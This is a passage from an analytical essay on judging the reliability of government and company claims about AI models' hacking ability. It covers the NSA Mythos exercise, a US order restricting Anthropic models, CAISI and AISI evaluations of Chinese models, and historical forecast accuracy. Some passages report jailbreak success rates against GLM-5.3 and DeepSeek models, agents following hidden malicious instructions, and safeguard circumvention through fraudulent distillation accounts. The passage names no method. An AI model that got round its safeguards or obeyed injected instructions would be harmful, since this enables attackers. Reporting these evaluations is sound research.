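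There is slightly more evidence about human help. Earlier in June, Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to put Mythos to use. Nobody has said whether they took part in the exercise. If they did, the result may show what a team of experts can do with Mythos, and the test was less independent of Anthropic than one that officials ran alone. The engineers would also have improved elicitation, so the result might be closer to the model's full ability.

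The state of the networks could matter most. In September 2026, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, said decades of delayed maintenance had left them in "potential peril" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). He wasn't discussing the Mythos exercise, and the agencies may have tested other systems, but his remark makes it more plausible that a less capable model would have found flaws too.

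Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Mythos is far better at this work than earlier models. If it is, it would find serious flaws within hours 90% of the time. If it isn't, it might still do so 10% of the time on well-maintained networks and 70% of the time on neglected ones. Learning that Mythos found serious flaws within hours should then raise the reader's belief to 90% if the networks were well maintained, but only to 56% if they were neglected. A reader who considers both equally likely should average the 10% and the 70% to get 40%, which leads to a belief of 69%.

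A defender shouldn't find the neglected case reassuring, because it would mean that the networks were in danger from many models, including ones that anyone can download.

### An order without published reasons

The day after Warner spoke, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos, to the public three days earlier. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers.

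The government did not publish the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Just Security thought the department had probably relied on a 2018 export law, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department often does this for sales of chips to China, but had never issued such a broad order about an AI model.

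Much of what the public knows about the government's case therefore comes from Anthropic, the other party to the dispute. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and said this revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that the government and AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal way to defeat them.

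Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. But it made specific statements that officials could have contradicted, and it named a competing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which others could try the same task. The government's side offered nothing comparable that others could check.

Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, gave another reported reason in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*: unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. That would be a failure of the company's security, and it would be little evidence of what the models can do.

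Some of the government's evidence may have come from a company. IBTimes UK relayed a Fortune report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised his researchers' concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that this triggered the order. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, so its interests conflict. If Fortune is right and officials didn't repeat the researchers' work, the order rested on one company's claim about another company's product. Virtual Uncle suggested instead that the NSA exercise was the real reason for the order. If so, Warner's remark and the order are not separate signs of danger, because both rest on the same exercise.

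A reader who can't tell which account is true has the same problem as in the earlier example of an unknown source, where a 30% chance of a real test raised belief by only six points.

### "Not uniquely good"

In an open letter two days after the order, more than 100 security experts asked the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director to lift it. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group. The experts called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could also do what had alarmed the government.

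Many of the signatories use several AI models to look for flaws, so they could compare the models from experience. They also wanted their tools back, and they probably hadn't seen any secret evidence. AISI's public results partly support the signatories. GPT-5.5 had scored about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's hardest challenges, but Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 had done clearly worse on the simulated corporate network. Neither result covers Mythos 5, the model in the order.

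If the experts were right, the government had less reason to single out Anthropic. But the NSA exercise would then be more worrying, because taking Mythos away from foreigners wouldn't protect government networks from people using the other models.

The government lifted the restrictions after more than two weeks. By then, Anthropic had offered officials more early access and was working with the White House on a common way to score how serious such findings are. President Trump had also met Dario Amodei and said he no longer considered him a national security threat.

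A model doesn't lose its hacking ability in two weeks, so ability alone probably doesn't explain the order. Perhaps officials learned that the problem was smaller than they had thought, or Anthropic fixed enough of it, or the officials' aim had been early access. Without published reasons for the order, readers can't tell from its end whether the original evidence was good.

### Proofs that anyone can check

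Five months later, Anthropic made a claim about security that outsiders could examine in full. On 30 November 2026, it published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

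Checking the proof removes most of the need to trust Anthropic. A company might exaggerate and a model might make things up, but a proof of a false theorem has almost no chance of passing the check, so an accepted proof is very strong evidence that the theorem is true.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the description in English, though, and work out which real systems, such as a bank's, the theorem affects. A panel of cryptographers did this in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main finding is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The panel found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging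 keys and signing messages, but expected it to improve. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

On 3 December, NIST, the agency that issued those standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in them. NIST has a reputation to protect, but the papers are public, so any cryptographer who thinks the agency is wrong can show why.

That same week, American officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged organisations to switch faster because of other, still-unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Britain's NCSC said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

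The NCSC's explanation was short and revealed very little to attackers. Without it, readers could easily have mistaken Anthropic's papers for the evidence behind the warning, and dismissed the warning because the panel had found no break.

Publishing one set of findings and withholding the other makes sense. Anthropic's attack did not break the standards, so spies couldn't use the paper to read anyone's messages. An attack on cryptography in use today might help them do that before anyone could switch. The public will therefore often have the least evidence about the most dangerous discoveries. Secrecy doesn't show whether officials are right or bluffing, because they can have good reason to withhold strong evidence and can also keep weak evidence secret.

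In this case, readers could act without settling the question, because the panel had recommended the same move on public evidence. The secret discoveries affected only how fast to make it.

### Reasons to trust evidence nobody can see

One reason to give a claim some weight when its evidence is secret is that officials sometimes act on it against their own interests, as the government did with the June order. Ferren argued that the order wasted time in which American organisations could have been fixing their software, and made allies doubt that they could rely on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders about that reliance. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The order also went against the administration's general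 policy of leaving AI companies alone, which it had reaffirmed ten days earlier by making the tests in Executive Order 14409 voluntary.

Suppose officials with strong evidence of danger would issue such an order 60% of the time, and officials with weak evidence only 3% of the time. The order is then 20 times as likely if the evidence is strong, and a reader who initially put the chance of strong evidence at 20% should raise it to 83%. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over surveillance and autonomous weapons. If that quarrel made officials willing to act on weak evidence 20% of the time, the order is only 3 times as likely if the evidence is strong, and the reader should raise the estimate only to 43%. The same order against a company the administration liked would have been much better evidence.

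Even an action as serious as going to war shows only that officials believed a claim. The United States went to war in Iraq partly because officials believed it had weapons that didn't exist.

Cleared legislators provide another safeguard. A member of an intelligence committee can ask to see the test report, question the people who ran the exercise and recall the agency's chief to explain discrepancies. An official who misleads the committee risks the agency's budget and possibly prosecution. Rudd therefore had good reason not to invent a result, and his account to Warner deserves more trust than an anonymous rumour.

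Even legislators with security clearances usually begin with a summary that someone else chose. In 2002, clearances didn't help senators discover that almost everything they heard about Iraq's mobile weapons units came from one informant, code-named Curveball. On AI, legislators' information may also come from the developer. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed-door briefing on Mythos with a live demonstration. The committee's Democrats also asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic. A demonstration can show that a model does something remarkable once, but the company chooses the task.

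The agencies may not share their evidence with each other either. In July 2026, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. A cabinet official who restricts a model may not have read the NSA's results, so the restriction wouldn't necessarily reflect what the NSA knows. In August, legislators attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

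The strongest argument against relying on secret evidence is that mistakes in it last longer. When Anthropic published a request rate that was hundreds of times too high, it corrected the figure a day later. Warner's sentence stood for 12 days before an official with apparent knowledge of the exercise, speaking anonymously to a reporter, corrected it in public. Without that correction, outsiders would have had only Warner's version and Joshi's doubts about it.

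Secrecy also allows officials to choose which results get out. If an agency runs ten exercises and the public hears only about the most dramatic one, an accurate account of it will still give the wrong impression of what the model usually does. There is no sign that this happened with Mythos, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

### What officials could safely publish

An agency can reveal a lot about a test without naming the flaws it found. The NSA could have published something like this invented statement: "In an authorised test, Mythos Preview began with an ordinary user's account on copies of 12 systems. With two specialists guiding it, the model took control of nine within six hours. A similar team without it needed three weeks." Those three sentences would fill most of the table of unknowns without telling a foreign spy which systems to attack or how.

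Even such a statement could show adversaries that American networks are weak, so the agency could fairly wait until engineers have repaired the flaws. But Warner had already said publicly that almost all of the classified systems had been breached, so details that made this less alarming would have revealed little more. It is even less clear what secrecy protects in the voluntary testing programme. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director wouldn't even say which companies take part.

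For the June order, Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would end the restriction and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. Publishing the last of these would have answered the security experts directly. If officials had tested GPT-5.5 the same way and found it harmless, they could have said so without describing the method.

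When officials can't release even a summary, they can ask a panel of outsiders with security clearances to examine the evidence and publish a verdict. The verdict is worth more if the agency doesn't choose all the members and if they can publish a disagreement. A panel that always agreed with the agency would add no support to its claims, however distinguished the members.

An agency can also let outsiders check a secret claim later by publishing a digital fingerprint of its report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. When the agency releases the report years afterwards, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that officials didn't rewrite their conclusions. The fingerprint doesn't show that the report is true, but analysts who know that outsiders will eventually read their exact words have a reason to choose them carefully.

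Some secret discoveries in cryptography allow an even better test. If officials say they can break a certain kind of encryption, outsiders can encrypt a random message with a new key and ask them to decrypt it. A correct answer would prove the ability without revealing the method. This works only for attacks that are already practical, and a discovery that poses no immediate threat may be years from being practical.

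## How reliable are official assessments of a rival country's models?

American officials often don't need anyone's permission to test a Chinese model. Many of China's best models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can download and run it. The developer can't give officials a weaker version or withhold the model after a bad result. But the officials work for a government competing with China, so they have a stake in what they find.

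### Testing without the developer

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the American centre tested a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. Its staff downloaded a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers, and ran it on their own cloud servers. They checked their setup by reproducing scores that Z.ai had reported on two public tests. In mathematics they used a prompt from Z.ai, although they could easily have made the model look worse by leaving it out, which lowered the score by 5–10%.

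Other people can test the same open-weight model that an official body has assessed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and CAISI found in September that it was the best open-weight model at hacking. That month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got round the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic sells a competing model and stresses that model's safeguards, so it had an interest in this result. In October, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI safety institute had found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor. The three organisations measured different things, so their results don't fully confirm each other, but each organisation knew that others could expose a false result.

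A model's weights aren't always available when it is assessed. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights only by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, and they could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted.

Officials also can't download models that a company keeps private. The security expert Alex Stamos said it was quite possible that Chinese developers "have things privately that are really, really good", according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

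### "American AI dominates"

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI published its first results that September, covering three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 sets of tasks, some of them unpublished. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

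The size of the gap depended on the subject. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 89.8% and 89%. "Trailing far behind" fairly describes the first result but not the second.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. These warnings are useful to a business choosing a model, but they matter less for judging what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model, since the attacker can remove its safeguards.

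The next evaluation, in December 2025, covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi still scored 40% on Cybench, though it beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%. In CAISI's tests, it agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

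When testers have a national stake in the result, their findings are more informative when they go against that stake. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a Chinese model is well behind. A disinterested tester might report that the model is behind 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't, so that report would raise the reader's belief to 93%. A tester who wants America to be ahead might report it 95% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false, so the same report would raise the belief only to 78%. But if that tester reports that the Chinese model has caught up, the reader's belief that it has would rise from 40% to 89%.

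CAISI has published several findings that don't suit Lutnick's message. In 2025, it found that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's new model was usually cheaper. It also found that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, though the model was weaker than American models against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model. CAISI's figures therefore deserve more trust than Lutnick's summary of them.

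### How CAISI calculated eight months

CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own data as showing that the model was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out only two months earlier.

The calculation uses item response theory, a method for marking exams in which students may have answered different questions. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here, the students are AI models and the questions are test tasks. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

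P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under the formula, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then put the abilities on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

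DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, the expected success rate is 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

To express the gap in months rather than points, CAISI identified the American model that DeepSeek's most resembled, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's best models and found that the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

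The margin of error on DeepSeek's score was 28 points either way. If American models went from about 800 points to 1,260 in eight months, they gained nearly 58 points a month, so this margin equals only about half a month of progress. Some of the scores show that the choice of tasks matters far more.

| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
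| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 87% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 90% | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 73% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 41% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | No result | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 on the first three tests, as DeepSeek's data suggested, but clearly behind on the last three. ARC-AGI-2 was CAISI's only abstract reasoning test, so that one result accounted for a fifth of the weight. For the hacking test, CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the formula to estimate the rest.

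DeepSeek chose which tests to report, and a company will prefer those on which it does well. CAISI says it committed to its tests before seeing the results, which rules out picking only the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But it could still have chosen subjects where Chinese models were already known to be weak, such as hacking, though a government also has good reason to care about those subjects.

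The eight-month gap is an average, so the gap could be small in mathematics and large in hacking. It also measures how long ago an American model was as good as DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek may take more or less time than that to match GPT-5.5.

### Tests that outsiders can't see

DeepSeek can't check its score on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, because CAISI built the test and keeps the tasks secret. Outsiders can't see whether the tasks are fair, whether the scoring has bugs or whether the tasks happen to suit American models. Two of the three tests that put DeepSeek furthest behind require readers to trust a government with a stake in the result.

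A developer can train a model on public tests, by accident or on purpose, and the scores then overstate the model's ability. For example, a model might be able to solve half of 100 problems but have memorised the answers to 40 of them, chosen at random. It would get those 40 right and half of the other 60, so it would score 70%, whereas it would score about 50% on a secret test of similar difficulty.

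Both arguments are good, but the pattern in DeepSeek's scores doesn't show that DeepSeek trained its model on the public tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model, has almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public software test and 41% on PortBench. Perhaps both models were trained on the public questions, or PortBench is harder for weaker models. DeepSeek's model did badly on the hacking test even though its questions are public, which also counts against memorisation as the whole explanation.

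CAISI's secret tests also have a flaw that could favour American models. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so their developers never see the questions, but it tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by sending the questions to cloud services. Someone on the American side could in principle have kept them. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but CAISI could remove the doubt by replacing some of the questions after each evaluation.

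Publishing retired questions would also help with the first problem, because anyone could run them on the same DeepSeek weights and see whether they got the same score as CAISI. CAISI has promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but that would help less than the questions. ARC-AGI-2 is already a partial remedy, since a private foundation wrote it and a few outsiders may have seen the questions.

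### Other estimates of the gap

Britain's AISI has its own hacking tasks, so its results are a better check on CAISI than a second reading of CAISI's scores. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on short tasks as an American model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it did worse than an American model that was released seven months before it and hadn't been at the frontier. The two agencies agreed more closely on GLM-5.2. Both found it similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, though AISI put it further back on the simulated network.

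AISI said it had probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The two agencies' cost figures look very different, but the agencies used different American models for comparison. Depending on the test, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, which it considered about equally capable. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and $85 with Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model that did equally well on AISI's short tasks. If DeepSeek's model matches Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek claims, it is also very cheap for its capability.

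Private estimates vary more. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023 (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). This is close to CAISI's figure, although Epoch AI published it before DeepSeek V4 Pro existed. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) had put the gap at three to six months, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months in June 2026.

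AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, by contrast, reports that researchers at Stanford University thought China had "nearly erased any US lead". That can be consistent with a gap of several months. On the mathematics test in the table, three percentage points separate DeepSeek V4 Pro from GPT-5.5, and no model can score above 100%. A reader who looked only at that test would think China had almost caught up.

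The release of Kimi K3 showed how quickly such estimates can seem out of date. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an outside evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see. A week later, the joint assessment from NIST and AISI found it significantly behind the best American models at hacking. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the American models did so 20 times on average.

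A model can be excellent at designing web pages and mediocre at hacking, so both accounts may be right. But the agencies estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from the Chrome test alone, and called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, something no model had done before April.

### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

Officials make claims about how Chinese models were made as well as what they can do. The most serious claim is that Chinese companies copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller ones, but American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs.

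In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI and its backer Microsoft soon accused DeepSeek of training R1 on data stolen from their models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The accusation became an official finding that April, when the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The report called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The phrase has no fixed meaning here, because the committee isn't an intelligence agency. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the committee cited testimony from OpenAI, which said that DeepSeek "circumvented" OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. Unless the committee's staff examined OpenAI's records, the finding only repeats the company's claim.

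Exactly a year later, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute quoted the committee's finding in testimony before it and said that the claims "have been corroborated by independent reporting". The footnote for that claim cites two news stories, both from 29 January 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had used its models, and Fortune reported that the White House AI adviser said DeepSeek had done so.

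Neither story provides much corroboration. The first is about an investigation by the company that made the accusation. The adviser in the second may have seen secret intelligence or may have been repeating what OpenAI believed. Both stories came out 11 weeks before the committee's report, so the reporters can't have been checking its findings.

A reader who starts at 50% and gives OpenAI's accusation a likelihood ratio of 3 should end at 75%. Counting the committee's finding and the two news stories as three more independent pieces of evidence with the same ratio would wrongly raise this to 99%.

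Mahmood also mentioned evidence that didn't depend on OpenAI. V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, often identified itself as ChatGPT, which anyone could check by asking it. Mahmood took this as a sign of large-scale copying. But by 2024 the internet was full of text copied from ChatGPT, so a model could learn to do this from ordinary web pages. Large-scale copying is also hard to reconcile with another estimate in the same testimony, that DeepSeek's first attempts probably produced only a few thousand samples.

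Stronger evidence of copying by Chinese companies appeared in February 2026. Anthropic reported that attackers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and attributed over 13 million of these to the Chinese developer MiniMax. These figures came from Anthropic's own records, so they were independent of OpenAI's claim. OpenAI sent the committee a new memo that month accusing several Chinese companies. Google and xAI have made similar accusations.

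All these companies compete with Chinese developers and would benefit from restrictions on them. But they have separate customers and records, so they are unlikely to have all made the same honest mistake. Together, their accounts make it very probable that some Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers. The accounts are weaker evidence about R1, because Anthropic's figures describe later campaigns, most of them by another company. A developer's records also show only that someone asked a huge number of questions, not what they did with the answers.

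Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much the copying helped. The one argument in the testimony was that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind, as one would expect if they were copying. This argument is weak, because a steady lag could also come from reading American research or from having fewer advanced chips. A good estimate would help officials forecast whether China could overtake the United States, since a company that depends on copying needs a more advanced model to copy. It would not affect the danger to a hospital under attack, because a copied model can hack as well as an original one.

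### OpenAI's estimate of its own lead

Before DeepSeek released R1, officials had relied on a developer's estimate of America's lead. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek then became the first developer outside the United States to reproduce OpenAI's advance in reasoning, and many national security officials were surprised by how quickly it did so.

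The estimate may not have been far wrong. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later. But release dates are a poor measure of a lead, since OpenAI had the model before it told the public. It is also unclear when OpenAI briefed the officials and which competitors it had in mind.

OpenAI knew its own progress better than anyone, but it couldn't see DeepSeek's internal work. Estimating a lead requires knowing both sides' progress, and an intelligence agency might learn about DeepSeek's from intercepts or informants. If officials had no such evidence, they were relying on OpenAI's guess about a company it didn't know well. Officials may have kept relying on industry estimates. The committee's 2025 report included one from an unnamed American AI executive that China was only three months behind, according to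 Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*.

Chinese researchers can supply some of the information that American companies lack. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, a researcher named Yao says that his country is expert at getting the most out of few chips but still lacks the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". A Chinese researcher has little to gain from flattering America, so this is decent evidence that the gap between the two countries is real, although it doesn't show how many months China is behind.

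A Chinese agency that wanted to measure the gap would be in a worse position than CAISI. America's best models are closed, so the agency couldn't download them or ask the developers to switch off the safeguards. It would have to test the versions sold to ordinary customers, and could easily mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

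## How accurate have official estimates of capability been?

American intelligence agencies have badly misjudged a rival's technology before, most famously in the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later, it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. The agencies then had to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviets would deploy.

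In December 1957, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype intercontinental ballistic missiles by mid-1959. In August 1958, they estimated that it could have 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. By August 1960, the agencies no longer agreed, so their joint estimate contained three forecasts.

| Forecast made in August 1960 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | By mid-1963 |
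|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy stood to gain from a low one because they competed with the Air Force for money. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged fear of it by boasting that one factory had made 250 missiles in a year.

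American intelligence agencies could not at first count Soviet missile launchers, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful mission of the secret Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, satellites had covered most of the likely sites, and the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. This was still too high, since the Soviets probably had four, not counting test pads.

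The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was therefore nearly 40 times too high, and the Army and Navy's was more than 12 times too high. Rivalry over budgets can explain why the Air Force's number was four times the Army and Navy's, but not why all three were far too high. The agencies had mostly estimated what Soviet factories could build and then assumed that Soviet leaders would build much of it. They were right that the rocket worked, but it was huge and slow to prepare for launch, and Khrushchev decided to wait for better ones. An agency that predicts a wave of cyber attacks from a model's test scores is similarly inferring what people will do from what they could do.

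### How good are intelligence forecasts in general?

One famous failure is weak evidence of how often agencies are right. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability when they wrote it. Mandel and Barnes later checked whether each event had happened, leaving out forecasts whose outcomes were unclear.

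The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate such forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would get 0.25. The Canadian analysts got about 0.07, and more than nine in ten of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

The forecasts were also well calibrated, which means that events happened about as often as the analysts' probabilities implied. The errors were mostly from underconfidence, where an analyst might say 75% about events that happen 90% of the time. Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, perhaps because they feared the consequences of a confident mistake. Barnes had managed the unit, so he had an interest in a good result, but the scoring rule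 left him little room to make the forecasts look better than they were.

Later work is more mixed. Mandel and Barnes found similar skill in a larger set of the Canadian unit's forecasts in 2018. That same year, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff bet on the same questions, and the market did better. Mandel replied that it was too soon to tell, because the comparison relied on other people's guesses about what probabilities the reports' writers meant. In 2025, Jeffrey Friedman reported that about 2,000 national security officials were strongly overconfident when tested. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Those officials answered alone and quickly, whereas managers reviewed the Canadian unit's reports, which may explain much of the difference.

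There are good reasons to doubt that the Canadian result applies to AI. Forecasters who expect little change are usually right about politics, since most governments survive the next six months and most border disputes don't become wars, but they will usually be wrong about AI models. Political analysts also get quick feedback and have hundreds of past elections and coups to learn from, while nobody has seen earlier cases of criminals acquiring AI agents. And Mandel and Barnes could score the Canadian forecasts only because the events were clear enough to check.

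### Scoring the British forecasts

The UK's NCSC has published the most detailed official forecasts of AI's effect on hacking. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered about two years, and the NCSC's May 2025 assessment looked ahead to 2027. The table covers their main predictions, starting with those from January 2024.

| Forecast | NCSC's term | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
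|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Counts moved in different directions | Can't be scored without knowing what would have happened without AI |
| More advanced uses will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | No well-documented public case before 2025 | Right |
| AI will contribute to the ransomware threat within two years | Likely | Counts disagree | Too vague |
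| AI will give skilled attackers minimal help in moving through a network | None | Anthropic reported such help in 2025 | Probably too low |
| AI will improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | Most attacks still use familiar methods | Right so far |
| The biggest advance will be in finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly likely | Models have found large numbers of flaws | Right so far |
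| Most attackers will use or adapt existing AI models | Almost certain | Attackers use open models and resold access | Right so far |
| More kinds of attackers will get AI tools | Highly likely | The same | Right so far |
| Fully automated advanced attacks will arrive by 2027 | Unlikely | Models have done this in simulations | Depends on the reading |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility | No agreed measure | Too vague |
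| A divide will open between well-defended and vulnerable systems | Almost certain | No agreed measure | Too vague |
| Everyone will have AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Not close | Right, but very easy |
| AI will shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation | Almost certain | The only baseline is "days" | Needs a better baseline |

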